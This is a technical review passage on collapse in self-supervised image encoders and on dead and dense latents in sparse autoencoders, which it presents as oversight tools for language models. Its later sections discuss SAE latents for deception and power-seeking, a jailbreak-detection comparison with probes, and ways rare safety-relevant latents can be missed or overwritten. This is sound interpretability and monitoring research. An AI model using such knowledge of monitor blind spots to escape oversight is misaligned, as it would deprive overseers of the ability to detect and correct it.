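where Σ₀ is a weighted covariance of the differences between images and Σ₁ is a weighted covariance of the differences between views of the same image. If X stays fixed, the solution is W(t) = W(0) exp(Xt). Along a direction where images differ by 1 and views differ by 1.5, X is −0.5, so the weight shrinks as exp(−0.5t). By t = 10 less than 1% of it is left.

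In a simulation with 16 input dimensions, the researchers added noise to eight of them. Strong noise made some of the weight matrix's singular values vanish, as the theory predicts. The proof assumes that X is fixed, but in real training X depends on the codes and so changes with the weights.

This is partly intended, since developers choose the alterations to control what the encoder ignores. But the encoder also loses whatever else depends on the same direction. If recolouring makes colour differ more between two views of the same photograph than between different photographs, the encoder may drop colour, and its codes then won't distinguish ripe tomatoes from unripe ones.

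The other mechanism, *implicit regularization*, can operate even when the alterations are mild. It requires at least two layers. Jing and colleagues studied an encoder that multiplies the input by one matrix and then by another. During training the two matrices align, so that each singular value σ₁ of the first pairs up with a singular value σ₂ of the second. Each pair then grows according to

dσ₁/dt = σ₁σ₂² x and dσ₂/dt = σ₂σ₁² x,

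where x is the strength of the training signal in that direction. Large values grow disproportionately fast. Suppose x is 1 for two directions, and both layers start with a singular value of 0.2 in one direction and 0.1 in the other. By t = 12 the larger value has reached 1, while the smaller has only reached about 0.115. In a single-layer encoder both would have grown by the same factor, and the ratio between them would still be 2 to 1.

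As the codes of different images move apart, the training signal fades, so the directions that grow slowly can stay small. In a simulation with two 16-by-16 matrices, the two aligned as predicted, and the lowest few singular values stayed much smaller than the rest.

The paper concludes that the embeddings become low-rank, but its equations support a weaker claim. With mild alterations, x is positive, so no singular value ever shrinks. The small ones only grow more slowly, and how far they lag depends on their starting values and when training stops. We also cannot determine from the simulations how much each mechanism contributed to the missing dimensions in the ImageNet model.

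### Why the layer before the projector can stay healthy

SimCLR and many other methods put a small network called a *projector* between the encoder and the loss. The encoder's output is usually called the representation, and the projector's output is often called the embedding. Developers discard the projector after training and use the representation, but training with a projector makes a large difference. Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR with several projectors and measured how well a linear classifier could label ImageNet photographs from the representation.

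| Projector during training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 51.5 |
| Orthogonal matrix (rotates the representation without stretching it) | 52.2 |
| Trainable diagonal matrix | 60.2 |
| Trainable matrix | 61.1 |
| Fixed low-rank matrix | 62.3 |
| Fixed low-rank diagonal matrix | 62.7 |
| Two-layer nonlinear network | 66.5 |

The 2,048-dimensional representation underwent dimensional collapse when the model was trained without a projector. When a projector was added, the collapse occurred in the embedding, and the representation kept more of its dimensions.

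The two-layer analysis suggests why. The encoder's last layer can adjust to any rotation in the projector, so such a rotation has no effect, which fits the result for the orthogonal matrix. The projector's effect depends on how strongly it passes on each direction. A low-rank projector passes on only some directions, so the loss acts directly on only those.

Using the fixed low-rank diagonal projector amounts to computing the loss on only the first few coordinates of the representation. The other coordinates can still hold useful information because the encoder is a residual network, whose last block adds its output to its input. Training adjusts every coordinate of that input, and the addition carries them all into the representation.

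This account covers linear projectors. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that it does not fully explain why a nonlinear projector works, which has the best result in the table. In practice, measurements of collapse can differ between two neighbouring layers of the same network.

### Effective rank

The ordinary rank of a matrix counts its nonzero singular values. In a trained network, rounding errors and faint noise make nearly all of them nonzero, so the count is not much help. *Effective rank* is a smooth alternative. If σ_k are the singular values of the matrix whose rows are the embeddings, and p_k = σ_k / Σσ is each one's share of the total, then

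effective rank = exp(−Σ p_k ln p_k).

The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values' shares of their total. Four equal singular values each have a share of 0.25, so the entropy is ln 4 and the effective rank is 4. If the shares are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.1677 and the effective rank is about 1.18. The ordinary rank is 4 in both cases.

In *RankMe*, Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) proposed using effective rank to choose between encoders when no labels are available. They trained 110 models with five methods and compared the effective rank of the embeddings with the accuracy of classifiers on the representation, using 11 datasets. Within a method, higher rank generally went with higher accuracy, and choosing settings by rank achieved most of the performance of choosing them by labels.

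They describe high rank as necessary but not sufficient for good performance. On a dataset of car photographs, the VICReg model with the highest rank was not the best, and they note that some degenerate solutions have full rank. They advise using rank only to compare runs of the same method.

Effective rank also predicts performance in some cases outside vision. Whetten, Maison and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Early Prediction of Self-Supervised Speech Model Performance*, trained 30 speech models to fill in masked stretches of audio. The loss can be misleading in this task, as it can in matching views, because masking more audio raises the loss by making the task harder, yet can force the model to learn more about speech. After 50,000 training steps, the correlation between effective rank and the final word error rate was about −0.90, so a higher rank predicted fewer errors. For the training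 loss it was −0.30, meaning that a higher loss was weakly associated with fewer errors.

Those figures are for English recordings like the training data. For Basque speech, the correlation between the same early measurement and the final error rate was only 0.16. For recognising speakers it was 0.32, so a higher rank went with slightly more errors. The models performed very similarly to one another on both tasks, which makes ranking them unreliable, but these are also the tasks furthest from the training data.

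### A random code for every image

An encoder can do excellently on alignment, effective rank, the contrastive loss above and LeJEPA's penalty by recognising which image a view came from and outputting a random 64-dimensional code reserved for that image. Alignment is perfect because two views of an image always get the same code. If the codes are independent draws from an isotropic Gaussian, 10,000 of them have an effective rank of almost exactly 64. The contrastive loss is practically zero because random codes in 64 dimensions are far apart, and LeJEPA's penalty is the value expected for a true Gaussian sample.

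But its codes are useless for classification. A cat's code is no closer to another cat's than to a lorry's, so a classifier trained on some of the images does no better than chance on the others. The mutual information between image and code is still high, at ln 10,000 = 9.2 nats, because the code identifies one image out of 10,000. Anyone with the complete list of codes could look the image up, but the code has no relation to the image's content that would carry over to a new image.

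This example also shows a weakness in the usual argument for high rank. Garrido and colleagues motivate their measure with Cover's theorem, which implies that a linear classifier can fit its training labels more easily when its inputs have a higher rank. This is as true of random codes as of good ones. With 50 labelled images and random 64-dimensional codes, a linear classifier can fit any assignment of two labels perfectly, but it will be right only half the time on new images.

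Rank cannot detect the problem because shuffling the codes only reorders the rows of the embedding matrix. The shuffled codes in Saunshi and colleagues' tie kept the same contrastive loss, and they would keep the same effective rank too. So would any other measure computed from the codes without regard to which image each belongs to, including LeJEPA's penalty. Every good encoder therefore has a shuffled counterpart with the same scores, at least on a fixed set of images.

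An encoder of this sort is possible only if each view could have come from just one image. If crops of two dog photographs can look identical, the encoder must give those crops the same code, which links the codes of the two photographs. Saunshi and colleagues prove that when views of different inputs never coincide, any guarantee based only on the views and the contrastive loss is vacuous. A useful guarantee needs either enough overlap between views of different inputs or some assumption about the network.

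Something other than the loss usually keeps real networks from learning random codes. Saunshi and colleagues added weight decay, a common setting that discourages large weights, when training their flexible network on strings of +1 and −1. This barely changed the loss but raised the accuracy of a classifier on the codes from 74.1% to 89.5%.

HaoChen and Ma (2022) show in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning* that an encoder of limited capacity recovers groupings in the data that suit its architecture and ignores many others. This makes arbitrary codes less likely, but the encoder may still ignore groupings that a user needs.

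### Label-free measures compared on 260 models

If trained networks avoid shuffled codes, rank might still be useful in practice. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, August 2026) tested this by computing several measures for 260 vision models and comparing them with the accuracy of a linear classifier on six datasets. The comparison used Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the models in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite.

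Besides effective rank, they tested:

- *NE-Sum*, the total variance divided by the variance in the largest direction, which is high when variance is spread evenly.
- *Self-Cluster*, which is 1 when all the codes point the same way and about 0 when their directions are spread uniformly.
- *Intrinsic dimension*, the number of coordinates needed to describe the cloud of codes locally.

The estimate of intrinsic dimension uses each code's distances r₁ and r₂ to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. These distances are almost equal in a space of many dimensions. The estimate is 1 divided by the average of ln(r₂/r₁), so an average of 0.1 gives 10 dimensions and an average of 0.02 gives 50.

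The table gives the lowest and highest correlation with accuracy across the six datasets.

| Measure | All 260 models | The 32 self-supervised models |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 0.09 to 0.46 | −0.18 to 0.62 |
| Effective rank divided by number of dimensions | −0.55 to 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.61 |
| NE-Sum | −0.26 to 0.41 | 0.37 to 0.89 |
| Self-Cluster | −0.30 to 0.09 | −0.91 to −0.25 |
| Intrinsic dimension | −0.76 to −0.18 | −0.88 to 0.28 |

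When the researchers pooled the models, intrinsic dimension was the only measure that had a statistically significant correlation with accuracy on all six datasets, and lower values went with higher accuracy. This is consistent with the idea that high rank is good, because a curve that winds through 64 dimensions has an intrinsic dimension of 1 but can have an effective rank of 64.

Effective rank did much better within a single architecture, where 23 of 24 correlations were significant and the highest was 0.94, but some of this may be due to model size, since larger models often have more dimensions to fill. For RegNet models on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the correlation was 0.90 for effective rank but −0.54 after dividing by the number of dimensions. Model size is less likely to explain the results for intrinsic dimension, which remained a significant predictor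 on five of the six datasets after the researchers controlled for the number of parameters.

For the self-supervised models, Self-Cluster had strong correlations on five of the six datasets. The paper's discussion reports significant correlations on all six, but the detailed results show none on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. These figures are also less certain than the pooled ones because they come from only 32 models.

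The comparison is somewhat unfair to RankMe. Garrido and colleagues computed effective rank on the embedding, but Arputharaj and colleagues computed it on the representation because public model collections rarely include the projector. They also pooled models trained by different methods, which Garrido and colleagues advise against. Still, someone choosing a model from a public collection faces the same conditions.

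Even so, intrinsic dimension is not a test for usable content. Consider what happens if an encoder assigns each image a random angle θ and outputs the code (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, …, cos 32θ, sin 32θ). With enough images, the 64 coordinates have equal variances and no covariance, so the effective rank is close to 64, while the intrinsic dimension is close to 1. Both values look ideal even though the codes are as arbitrary as before.

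### LeJEPA's claims and the challenge to them

Balestriero and LeCun argue for the isotropic Gaussian because developers do not know what tasks their encoder will later serve. When a user fits a linear model to the codes from a limited number of labelled examples, the variance of the fitted weights is proportional to Σ 1/λ_k, where λ_k is the variance of the codes along direction k. Two directions with variances of 1 and 1 give a sum of 2. Variances of 1.9 and 0.1 have the same total but give 10.5, because it is hard to estimate a weight along a direction in which the codes barely vary. They prove that equal variances minimise this error, and that the Gaussian is the best shape for certain nonlinear methods.

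A large LeJEPA encoder reached 79% on ImageNet with a linear classifier. About 50 smaller architectures, trained on a ten-class subset, all scored between 91.5% and 95%. The Spearman correlation between low training loss and high accuracy was about 0.85, and it rose to almost 0.99 when the researchers divided the loss by λ^0.4, where λ is the weight on the penalty. They found the exponent by checking how it affected the correlation, which requires accuracy figures, so 0.85 is the safer estimate for a developer with no labels. That is still much higher than one would expect from the loss of most earlier methods.

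They also tested whether the penalty can correct a cloud of points that variance and covariance penalties would leave unchanged. They arranged the points in an X shape in two of the 512 coordinates, with equal variances and no covariance, and let gradient descent move them to reduce the penalty. With only 16 random directions, redrawn at each step, the X spread out into a Gaussian.

In November 2026, Das and Chaudhari challenged both the penalty and its target in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*. They took batches of 256 embeddings in 64 dimensions, confined each batch to a subspace, and adjusted the points within it to minimize the penalty. With 48 dimensions in use, the statistical test behind the penalty accepted every batch as an isotropic Gaussian, and the penalty was lower than for any of 1,000 true Gaussian samples. With 32 dimensions in use, the test still accepted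 90% of the batches.

Using more random directions does not help. If the embeddings vary equally in r of d dimensions, their variance along a random direction itself has a variance of

2(d − r) / (r(d + 2)),

which is 0.010 for r = 48 and d = 64. Even for a true Gaussian, the variance measured from B samples fluctuates with a variance of about 2/B, or 0.008 for a batch of 256. The signal is about as large as the noise, and neither depends on the number of directions. Larger batches do help, and with 1,024 embeddings the test correctly rejected the 48-dimensional batches.

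This experiment shows that the penalty can be small for a partly collapsed batch, but not that training will produce one. The researchers moved the points in each batch freely, whereas an encoder has to use the same weights for every batch. Their formula implies that for ordinary Gaussian batches, the average penalty is lowest when the embeddings are isotropic. With the weight in the published code, the average penalty is about 1.06 for embeddings that use 64 dimensions, 1.37 for 48 and 2.0 for 32. These differences are small compared with the penalty of 105 for identical embeddings, but over many training steps they favour using more dimensions.

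Measurements from training therefore matter more. Das and Chaudhari trained an encoder with LeJEPA's penalty on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and computed the *participation ratio* of its 64-dimensional embeddings. This is another count of the dimensions in use, equal to (Σλ_k)² / Σλ_k², where λ_k are the variances. It was 22.6 after 40 epochs and about 40 after 200. They used 10,000 images, and the same number of samples from an isotropic Gaussian would have given a ratio close to 64, so the embeddings were clearly not isotropic. But they had not collapsed to a handful of dimensions, and the ratio was still rising.

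Their second objection is that isotropic embeddings would be undesirable even if training could achieve them. In an isotropic Gaussian, an embedding's length is independent of its direction. But disagreement between views adds more to the loss when embeddings are long, so training can lower the loss by giving shorter embeddings to ambiguous images, whose views disagree most. Suppose two images have disagreements of 0.1 and 0.4, and one embedding must have length 1 and the other length 2. Each disagreement is multiplied by the squared length, so the total is 4 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.4 = 0.8 if the ambiguous image gets the shorter embedding, and 1.7 if it gets the longer one. Length then depends on what the image shows, which conflicts with the Gaussian target.

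To test this, they replaced LeJEPA's penalty with separate penalties on length and direction. On ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes, accuracy was 78.9% with LeJEPA's penalty, 81.0% with the separate penalties, and 80.0% when they added a term that made length and direction more independent. Their final version, PolarReg, reached 82.4%. On the full ImageNet, a large encoder trained for 100 epochs scored 77.2% with PolarReg and 75.6% with LeJEPA.

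Das and Chaudhari are promoting a rival method, and a gain of one or two points does not mean that LeJEPA fails. LeJEPA's encoders are accurate, and its loss predicted accuracy in the original experiments. But the challenge undermines the explanation that LeJEPA works because its embeddings are isotropic. A developer also cannot conclude from a small penalty that the encoder is using all its dimensions.

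Balestriero and LeCun call LeJEPA's performance stable across settings. Das and Chaudhari point out that in the original paper's results, accuracy varies by up to 3.8 points on ImageNet and 7.7 points on ImageNet-100, depending on the settings. None of this variation amounts to collapse, but a developer without labels would have trouble finding the best setting.

In *Beyond Isotropy in JEPAs*, Jenkinson Alvarez (2026) questions the use of any fixed target. The paper assumes that later tasks favour some directions over others, and judges a set of embeddings by the largest variance that any permitted task can produce. If the favoured directions are known, the best covariance can be calculated, and an isotropic one can be up to d times worse in d dimensions. If they are unknown, every fixed covariance has the same worst case, so switching to another fixed target would not solve the problem.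 The result does not refute Balestriero and LeCun's proofs, which use a different measure of risk, because the criterion here is variance, not classification error.

Jenkinson Alvarez's alternative, HamJEPA, puts the added structure in the predictor that links one view to the other, using equations from mechanics. It requires only that the embeddings stay sufficiently spread out. After 80 epochs on CIFAR-100, it beat LeJEPA's penalty by 9.7 percentage points with a linear classifier, averaged over two runs. Control versions without the mechanical properties kept the gain, so the experiments do not show that those properties caused it.

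## Dead and dense latents in sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It is an oversight tool that learns without labels, like the encoders in the previous sections. Its users hope that each latent will stand for one concept and activate only when that concept is present. Two kinds of latent do not behave this way. A *dead latent* has not activated on any input over a long, specified span of data, and a *dense latent* activates on a large share of inputs.

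### What an SAE computes

For an activation x and a dictionary of M latents, an SAE computes

z_i = w_i · (x − b) + b_i,

f_i = σ(z_i),

x̂ = f_1 d_1 + … + f_M d_M + b.

The encoder gives each latent a score z_i. σ sets most scores to zero, and a latent is active when f_i is above zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction d_i by f_i and adds the results to get x̂, an estimate of x. The vector b shifts the activation before encoding and shifts the reconstruction back afterwards, though some SAEs omit the first shift. M is usually much larger than the number of coordinates in x.

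Training reduces the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² while keeping few latents active, which developers arrange in three main ways. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used an L1 penalty to train SAEs on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. There σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i ‖d_i‖.

The penalty includes the lengths ‖d_i‖ because training could otherwise shrink every f_i and lengthen every direction to match, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. The penalty also makes active latents too weak. If the true strength along a direction of length 1 is 5 and λ is 1, the loss (5 − f)² + f is lowest at f = 4.5.

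Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) used TopK in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. TopK keeps the k highest scores for each input and sets the rest to zero, so the loss needs no sparsity penalty. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced JumpReLU SAEs in *Jumping Ahead*. Each latent has its own threshold θ_i, and scores above it pass through unchanged while all others become zero. The loss includes a penalty of λ times L0, the number of active latents. A tiny change to a threshold usually doesn't change the loss on a given input, so the threshold's gradient is usually zero. The researchers therefore use inputs whose scores lie very close to the threshold to estimate how changing it affects the average loss.

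Suppose four latents score 3, 1.2, 0.4 and −2. ReLU keeps the first three, while TopK with k = 2 and JumpReLU with thresholds of 1 keep only the first two. If the second score falls to 0.9, TopK still keeps it, but JumpReLU drops it.

This objective has a degenerate optimum. Gao and colleagues point out that an unlimited dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with only one active latent per input, by giving each activation its own direction. Such a dictionary would have no structure, like an image encoder that assigns a random code to each image. Real dictionaries are too small for this, but the example shows that better reconstruction at a given sparsity does not always mean a better dictionary.

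### Why overseers use SAEs

Many researchers believe that language models represent more concepts than they have dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A single coordinate of an activation then responds to several unrelated concepts. An SAE is meant to separate these concepts without anyone having to name them beforehand. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found latents related to deception, power-seeking, sycophancy, bioweapons and security flaws in code. They warn against reading much into this, because a model can represent lying without lying itself.

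In a 2025 online discussion, the interpretability researcher Marks argued that most of the value of interpretability comes from cases where no data can isolate the reasoning that worries the overseer. One of his examples is essentially the problem of telling an honest reporter from a human simulator.

Marks was responding to a Google DeepMind team that had tested SAEs on a more practical task, detecting harmful intent. The team trained classifiers and tested them on new kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. Classifiers that used SAE latents did worse than linear probes on the model's activations. Marks replied that even a perfect SAE might not beat the probes, so he took the result as weak evidence about SAEs in particular. Either way, an SAE needs latents that respond to the right things, which dead latents can't do because they never activate.

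### How a latent dies

A latent learns only from inputs that activate it. With an L1 penalty, the gradients for one input are

∂L/∂d_i = −2 f_i (x − x̂) + λ f_i d_i/‖d_i‖,

∂L/∂w_i = [−2 d_i · (x − x̂) + λ‖d_i‖] (x − b) if z_i > 0, and 0 otherwise.

If z_i is negative, f_i is zero and both gradients vanish. If this happens on every input, neither w_i nor d_i changes, so the latent cannot recover through its own updates. A large training step or a strong sparsity penalty can push a working latent into this state. In a TopK SAE, a latent with positive scores can also die if k others score higher on every input.

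Many latents are dead before training starts. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) traces this to activation coordinates that are large and nearly constant. Suppose one coordinate is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A latent whose random starting weight on that coordinate is 0.01 gets +10 from it on every input, so it is always active, and therefore dense. If the weight is −0.01, the latent gets −10 and never activates, so it is dead.

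They measure the severity of the offset by γ, the length of the average activation divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. With random starting weights, the share of latents whose scores are negative on all N inputs is about

Φ(−C/γ),

where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a, and C is 4.26 for N = 100,000. At γ = 1 this is about one latent in 100,000. At γ = 15 it is 39%, and it can never exceed 50%, because about half the latents start out pointing the same way as the offset.

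When only k of M latents can be active at once, competition leaves more of them dead. For large γ, the total share of dead latents is about Φ(t − C/γ), where t is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability k/M. This gives 98% for k = 64, M = 8,192 and γ = 15. Simon and colleagues measured the same share at the start of training an autoencoder on AlphaFold3, a protein-structure model with a γ of about 15. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation between γ and the starting death rate was 0.82 counting only latents with permanently negative scores, and 0.89 counting deaths from competition as well.

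### Bringing latents back

Some dead latents revive without special treatment. In experiments on synthetic data with γ = 20, latents that had been outcompeted recovered within about 200,000 training steps because the winning latents' scores fell. Latents with permanently negative scores could not recover until the shared vector b learned the average activation. At γ of 30 or more, b had moved only 50–70% of the way to that average after 2 million steps, and 75–90% of latents were still dead.

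The simplest fix is to start b near the average activation, which removes the offset. This alone reduced the share of latents dead at the start from 98% to under 5% for AlphaFold3, and from 83% to almost none for ESM3, another protein model. A centred SAE with 2,048 latents also captured more of the 187 known biological concepts in ESM3 than an uncentred one with 8,192 latents (100 versus 73).

Centring failed on Evo1, a genomic model, where 58% of latents were still dead after training. Four of its 4,096 principal components (perpendicular directions ranked by how much variance they capture) held 99% of the variance, so only latents aligned with those four could activate. Rescaling all components to equal variance eliminated the remaining dead latents at the start of training.

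Gao and colleagues also initialize each latent's encoder weights parallel to its decoder direction. A latent then activates on inputs that contain the direction it would add to the reconstruction, so it is more likely to be useful from the start.

Resampling replaces dead latents during training. In the version that *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) sets out, a program:

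1. lists the latents that have not activated;
2. picks a random input for each one and computes the reconstruction error x − x̂;
3. points the latent's decoder direction along that error;
4. sets its encoder weights to a tenth of the same vector, and its bias to zero.

The auxiliary loss, often called AuxK, instead trains dead latents to predict the reconstruction error e = x − x̂. The highest-scoring dead latents (typically 512) produce an estimate ê of this error, and AuxK adds ‖e − ê‖² to the training loss with a small weight, typically 1/32. Dead latents then receive a gradient that moves them towards the parts of the input that the live latents fail to reconstruct. Gao and colleagues put the extra computation at about 10%.

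Most implementations of AuxK apply ReLU to the dead latents' scores, so latents whose scores are always negative still get no gradient. Simon and colleagues found that AuxK mainly stops latents from dying while their competitors' scores are falling. In one layer of ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead at the end of ordinary training, compared with about 25% with AuxK and almost none with centring. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) instead lets a little of the negative scores through in the auxiliary task, and in a small synthetic test, gradients then reached the permanently negative latents.

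### Death rates in 2024 and now

Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it was inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens (words or parts of words). In Anthropic's three dictionaries of 2024, 2% of latents were dead in the one with about 1 million, 35% in the one with about 4 million, and 65% in the one with about 34 million, so the largest had only about 12 million working latents. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without remedies. With AuxK and matched starting directions, only 7% were dead in a 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4, which therefore had more working latents than Anthropic's largest.

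For language models, dead latents are now largely avoidable. Simon and colleagues were able to train SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) report 0.0% dead latents in dictionaries of 65,536 latents trained with AuxK on Qwen3-8B. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) applies SAEs to text embeddings for medical search. On embeddings from a Gemini model, AuxK cut the share of dead latents from 29% to 0.4%, although the result varied a lot across three runs.

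| Study | Target model | Latents | Remedy | Dead (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million | Not stated | 65 |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | 16 million | AuxK, matched directions | 7 |
| Naihin and Stambler | Qwen3-8B | 65,536 | AuxK, matched directions, centring | 0.0 |
| *Explanations that Transfer* | Gemini embeddings | 9,216 | None | 29.4 |
| *Explanations that Transfer* | Gemini embeddings | 9,216 | AuxK | 0.4 |
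| Simon and colleagues | AlphaFold3 | – | AuxK | 72 |

These rates are not strictly comparable, because the studies define dead latents differently. *Explanations that Transfer* counts a latent as dead only if no training document or query activates it. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies its auxiliary loss after 100 inactive training steps in one set of runs and 1,000 in another. A shorter window makes more latents look dead. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) reports that latents it had counted as dead still activated occasionally, but much too rarely for the counting window to detect.

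Dead latents resemble the spare latents that a variational autoencoder leaves unused, which can be harmless. In SAEs they are usually harmful, since Gao and colleagues found substantially worse reconstruction when many latents died.

A closer parallel is *codebook collapse* in vector-quantized autoencoders. These models replace each encoder output with the nearest entry in a learned list, the codebook. Training moves only the chosen entries towards the outputs assigned to them, so an entry that is never chosen does not move. If only 64 of 1,024 entries are in use, each code can carry at most 6 bits instead of 10. Developers often restart unused entries at recent encoder outputs, much like resampling. An SAE combines many latents on each input, so having 94% of its latents dead does not limit its information in such a simple way.

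### Dense latents

Researchers commonly call a latent dense if it activates on more than 10% of tokens, though some use a stricter threshold. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses the term "hyperactive" for a family of latents with activation rates above 90% and finds no clear meaning in their activation patterns. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) finds a latent active on 99.3% of samples. The latent's written explanation scored only 0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

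Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that dense latents made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary of about 131,000 latents, or fewer than 80. But these few latents appear in a large share of the explanations that an overseer reads. If 75 latents are each active on 20% of tokens, an average of 15 are active on each token. In an SAE that uses 60 latents per token, they would make up, on average, a quarter of each explanation.

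### Artifacts or real directions?

One view is that dense latents are by-products of training. Gao and colleagues often found them in pairs whose decoder directions were nearly opposite, and the less dense latent in each pair seemed uninterpretable. They conjectured that these pairs reflect a failure of optimization, in which one latent cancels activations that the other should not have had.

The number of dense latents also depends on the SAE's settings and design. When Gao and colleagues allowed 512 active latents at a time for GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 coordinates, the SAE learned many dense latents. An SAE allowed that many can reconstruct the activations well by learning the directions of greatest variance and using them on every input. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found more dense latents in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs than in Gated SAEs trained on the same activations.

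If dense latents are artifacts, removing them should help. *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* (Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith, 2025) presents a modified sparsity penalty that discourages latents from activating often. A commenter objected that dense latents might be axes of a part of the activation that is always in use. Splitting them into rarer latents could then improve interpretability scores while making the dictionary less faithful to what the model represents. The authors agreed that this was plausible and called their work a proof of concept.

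In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argued that dense latents are meaningful features rather than training artifacts. They studied the language model Gemma 2 2B, mainly with existing JumpReLU SAEs of about 16,000 latents per layer, and counted a latent as dense if it was active on more than 10% of tokens.

They first measured how strongly latents pair up, with the score

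s_i = max over j ≠ i of cos(w_i, w_j) × cos(d_i, d_j).

If two latents have opposite encoder weights and opposite decoder directions, the cosine similarity between their encoder weights and the cosine similarity between their decoder directions are both near −1, so the product of the two is near 1. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9 on this product. The pattern also appeared in TopK SAEs and in GPT-2.

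Such pairs are to be expected because a latent cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can take either sign. One is active at 3 when the quantity is +3, and the other is active at 3 when it is −3. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop version of the study, reports that the two latents in a pair never activate together. This is evidence against the cancellation conjecture, at least for those SAEs, because one latent can cancel another only while both are active.

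Sun and colleagues addressed the dispute more directly with a retraining test. They trained TopK SAEs on the last layer, identified the subspace that the dense latents spanned, deleted it from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. For comparison, they did the same with an equal number of non-dense latents. Almost no dense latents appeared in the SAE trained without the dense subspace, but many appeared in the comparison SAE. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The number of dense latents settled within about 100,000 steps, and longer training did not reduce it.

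They then sorted dense latents into types, using an automatic test for each.

| Type | Where it appears | What identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Sentence and paragraph trackers before layer 10, trackers of position in the whole text at all depths | Rank correlation above 0.4, in either direction, with distance from the last full stop, line break or start of text |
| Meaningful word | Early layers | Activation is predictable from whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb |
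| Context-binding | Middle layers | Strengthening the latent moves the model's text towards a topic from the same document |
| Nullspace | Last layers | Encoder weights lie partly in directions that barely affect which token comes next |
| Alphabet | Last layer | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes or suppresses share a first letter |
| Principal component | Many layers, usually one pair | Cosine similarity above 0.75 with the direction of greatest variance |

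The nullspace latents have some of the best causal evidence. In the last layer they made up 40% of dense latents, and their activation patterns looked meaningless. But removing certain ones changed the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. The effect mostly disappeared when the researchers froze the step that rescales activations, which suggests the model uses these directions to adjust its confidence. Removing other nullspace latents had almost no effect.

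Context-binding latents pose more of a problem for an overseer. In one document, a pair of these latents tracked casino facts and the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair tracked healthcare and press conferences. Strengthening either latent tended to move the model's continuation towards that latent's topic in the document at hand. A language model judging which latent a continuation matched could not decide in 2–5% of cases when it saw examples from the same document, and in 53–80% of cases when it saw examples from other documents. An explanation written from one document would therefore mislead someone reading another.

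The retraining test shows that dense latents depend on something in the activations and are not just random by-products of training, but it does not show that this something carries useful information. A large constant offset makes some latents activate on every input, and deleting its direction would remove them too, although a constant carries no information about any particular input. Sun and colleagues found a group of very dense latents aligned with the SAE's bias vector, which fits this explanation. The entropy and topic experiments are therefore stronger evidence that the model uses some dense directions.

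Individual dense latents may also be arbitrary even when their subspace is real. The workshop version reports that training from different random weights produces much the same subspace but different latents. Suppose two signals u and v are always present. Latents along u + v and u − v can reconstruct them as well as latents along u and v, with the same number active. Both pairs then score equally on the training objective, so an overseer who reads one latent at a time could see a different mixture of u and v after each training run.

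Sun and colleagues say they have explained less than half of the dense latents. They suspect that some are noisy combinations of rarer concepts, but cannot distinguish these from truly dense signals. They found most of the types in one small model, using one dictionary size and one sparsity setting per layer.

### What a count of dead latents misses

A working latent for a very rare concept can look dead. If a latent activates on a fraction p of tokens, the chance that it never activates in N tokens is about exp(−pN). Suppose a latent responds to instructions for making a particular weapon, which occur once in 100 million tokens. It would have about a 90% chance of looking dead over 10 million tokens. Resampling would then overwrite it, and the auxiliary loss would train it on the SAE's errors on ordinary text. An overseer who wants to keep such latents needs to test them on text that contains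 the concept before either method changes them.

SAEs sometimes capture rare concepts. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained SAEs on GraphCast, a weather-forecasting network. Tropical cyclones covered only about 1 in 10,000 locations in their test data, but one of the 4,096 latents followed individual storms. It scored 0.48 at detecting them, where 1 is perfect, while the best single coordinate of the activation scored 0.01. A latent active at 1 in 10,000 locations would normally fire about 1,000 times in 10 million samples.

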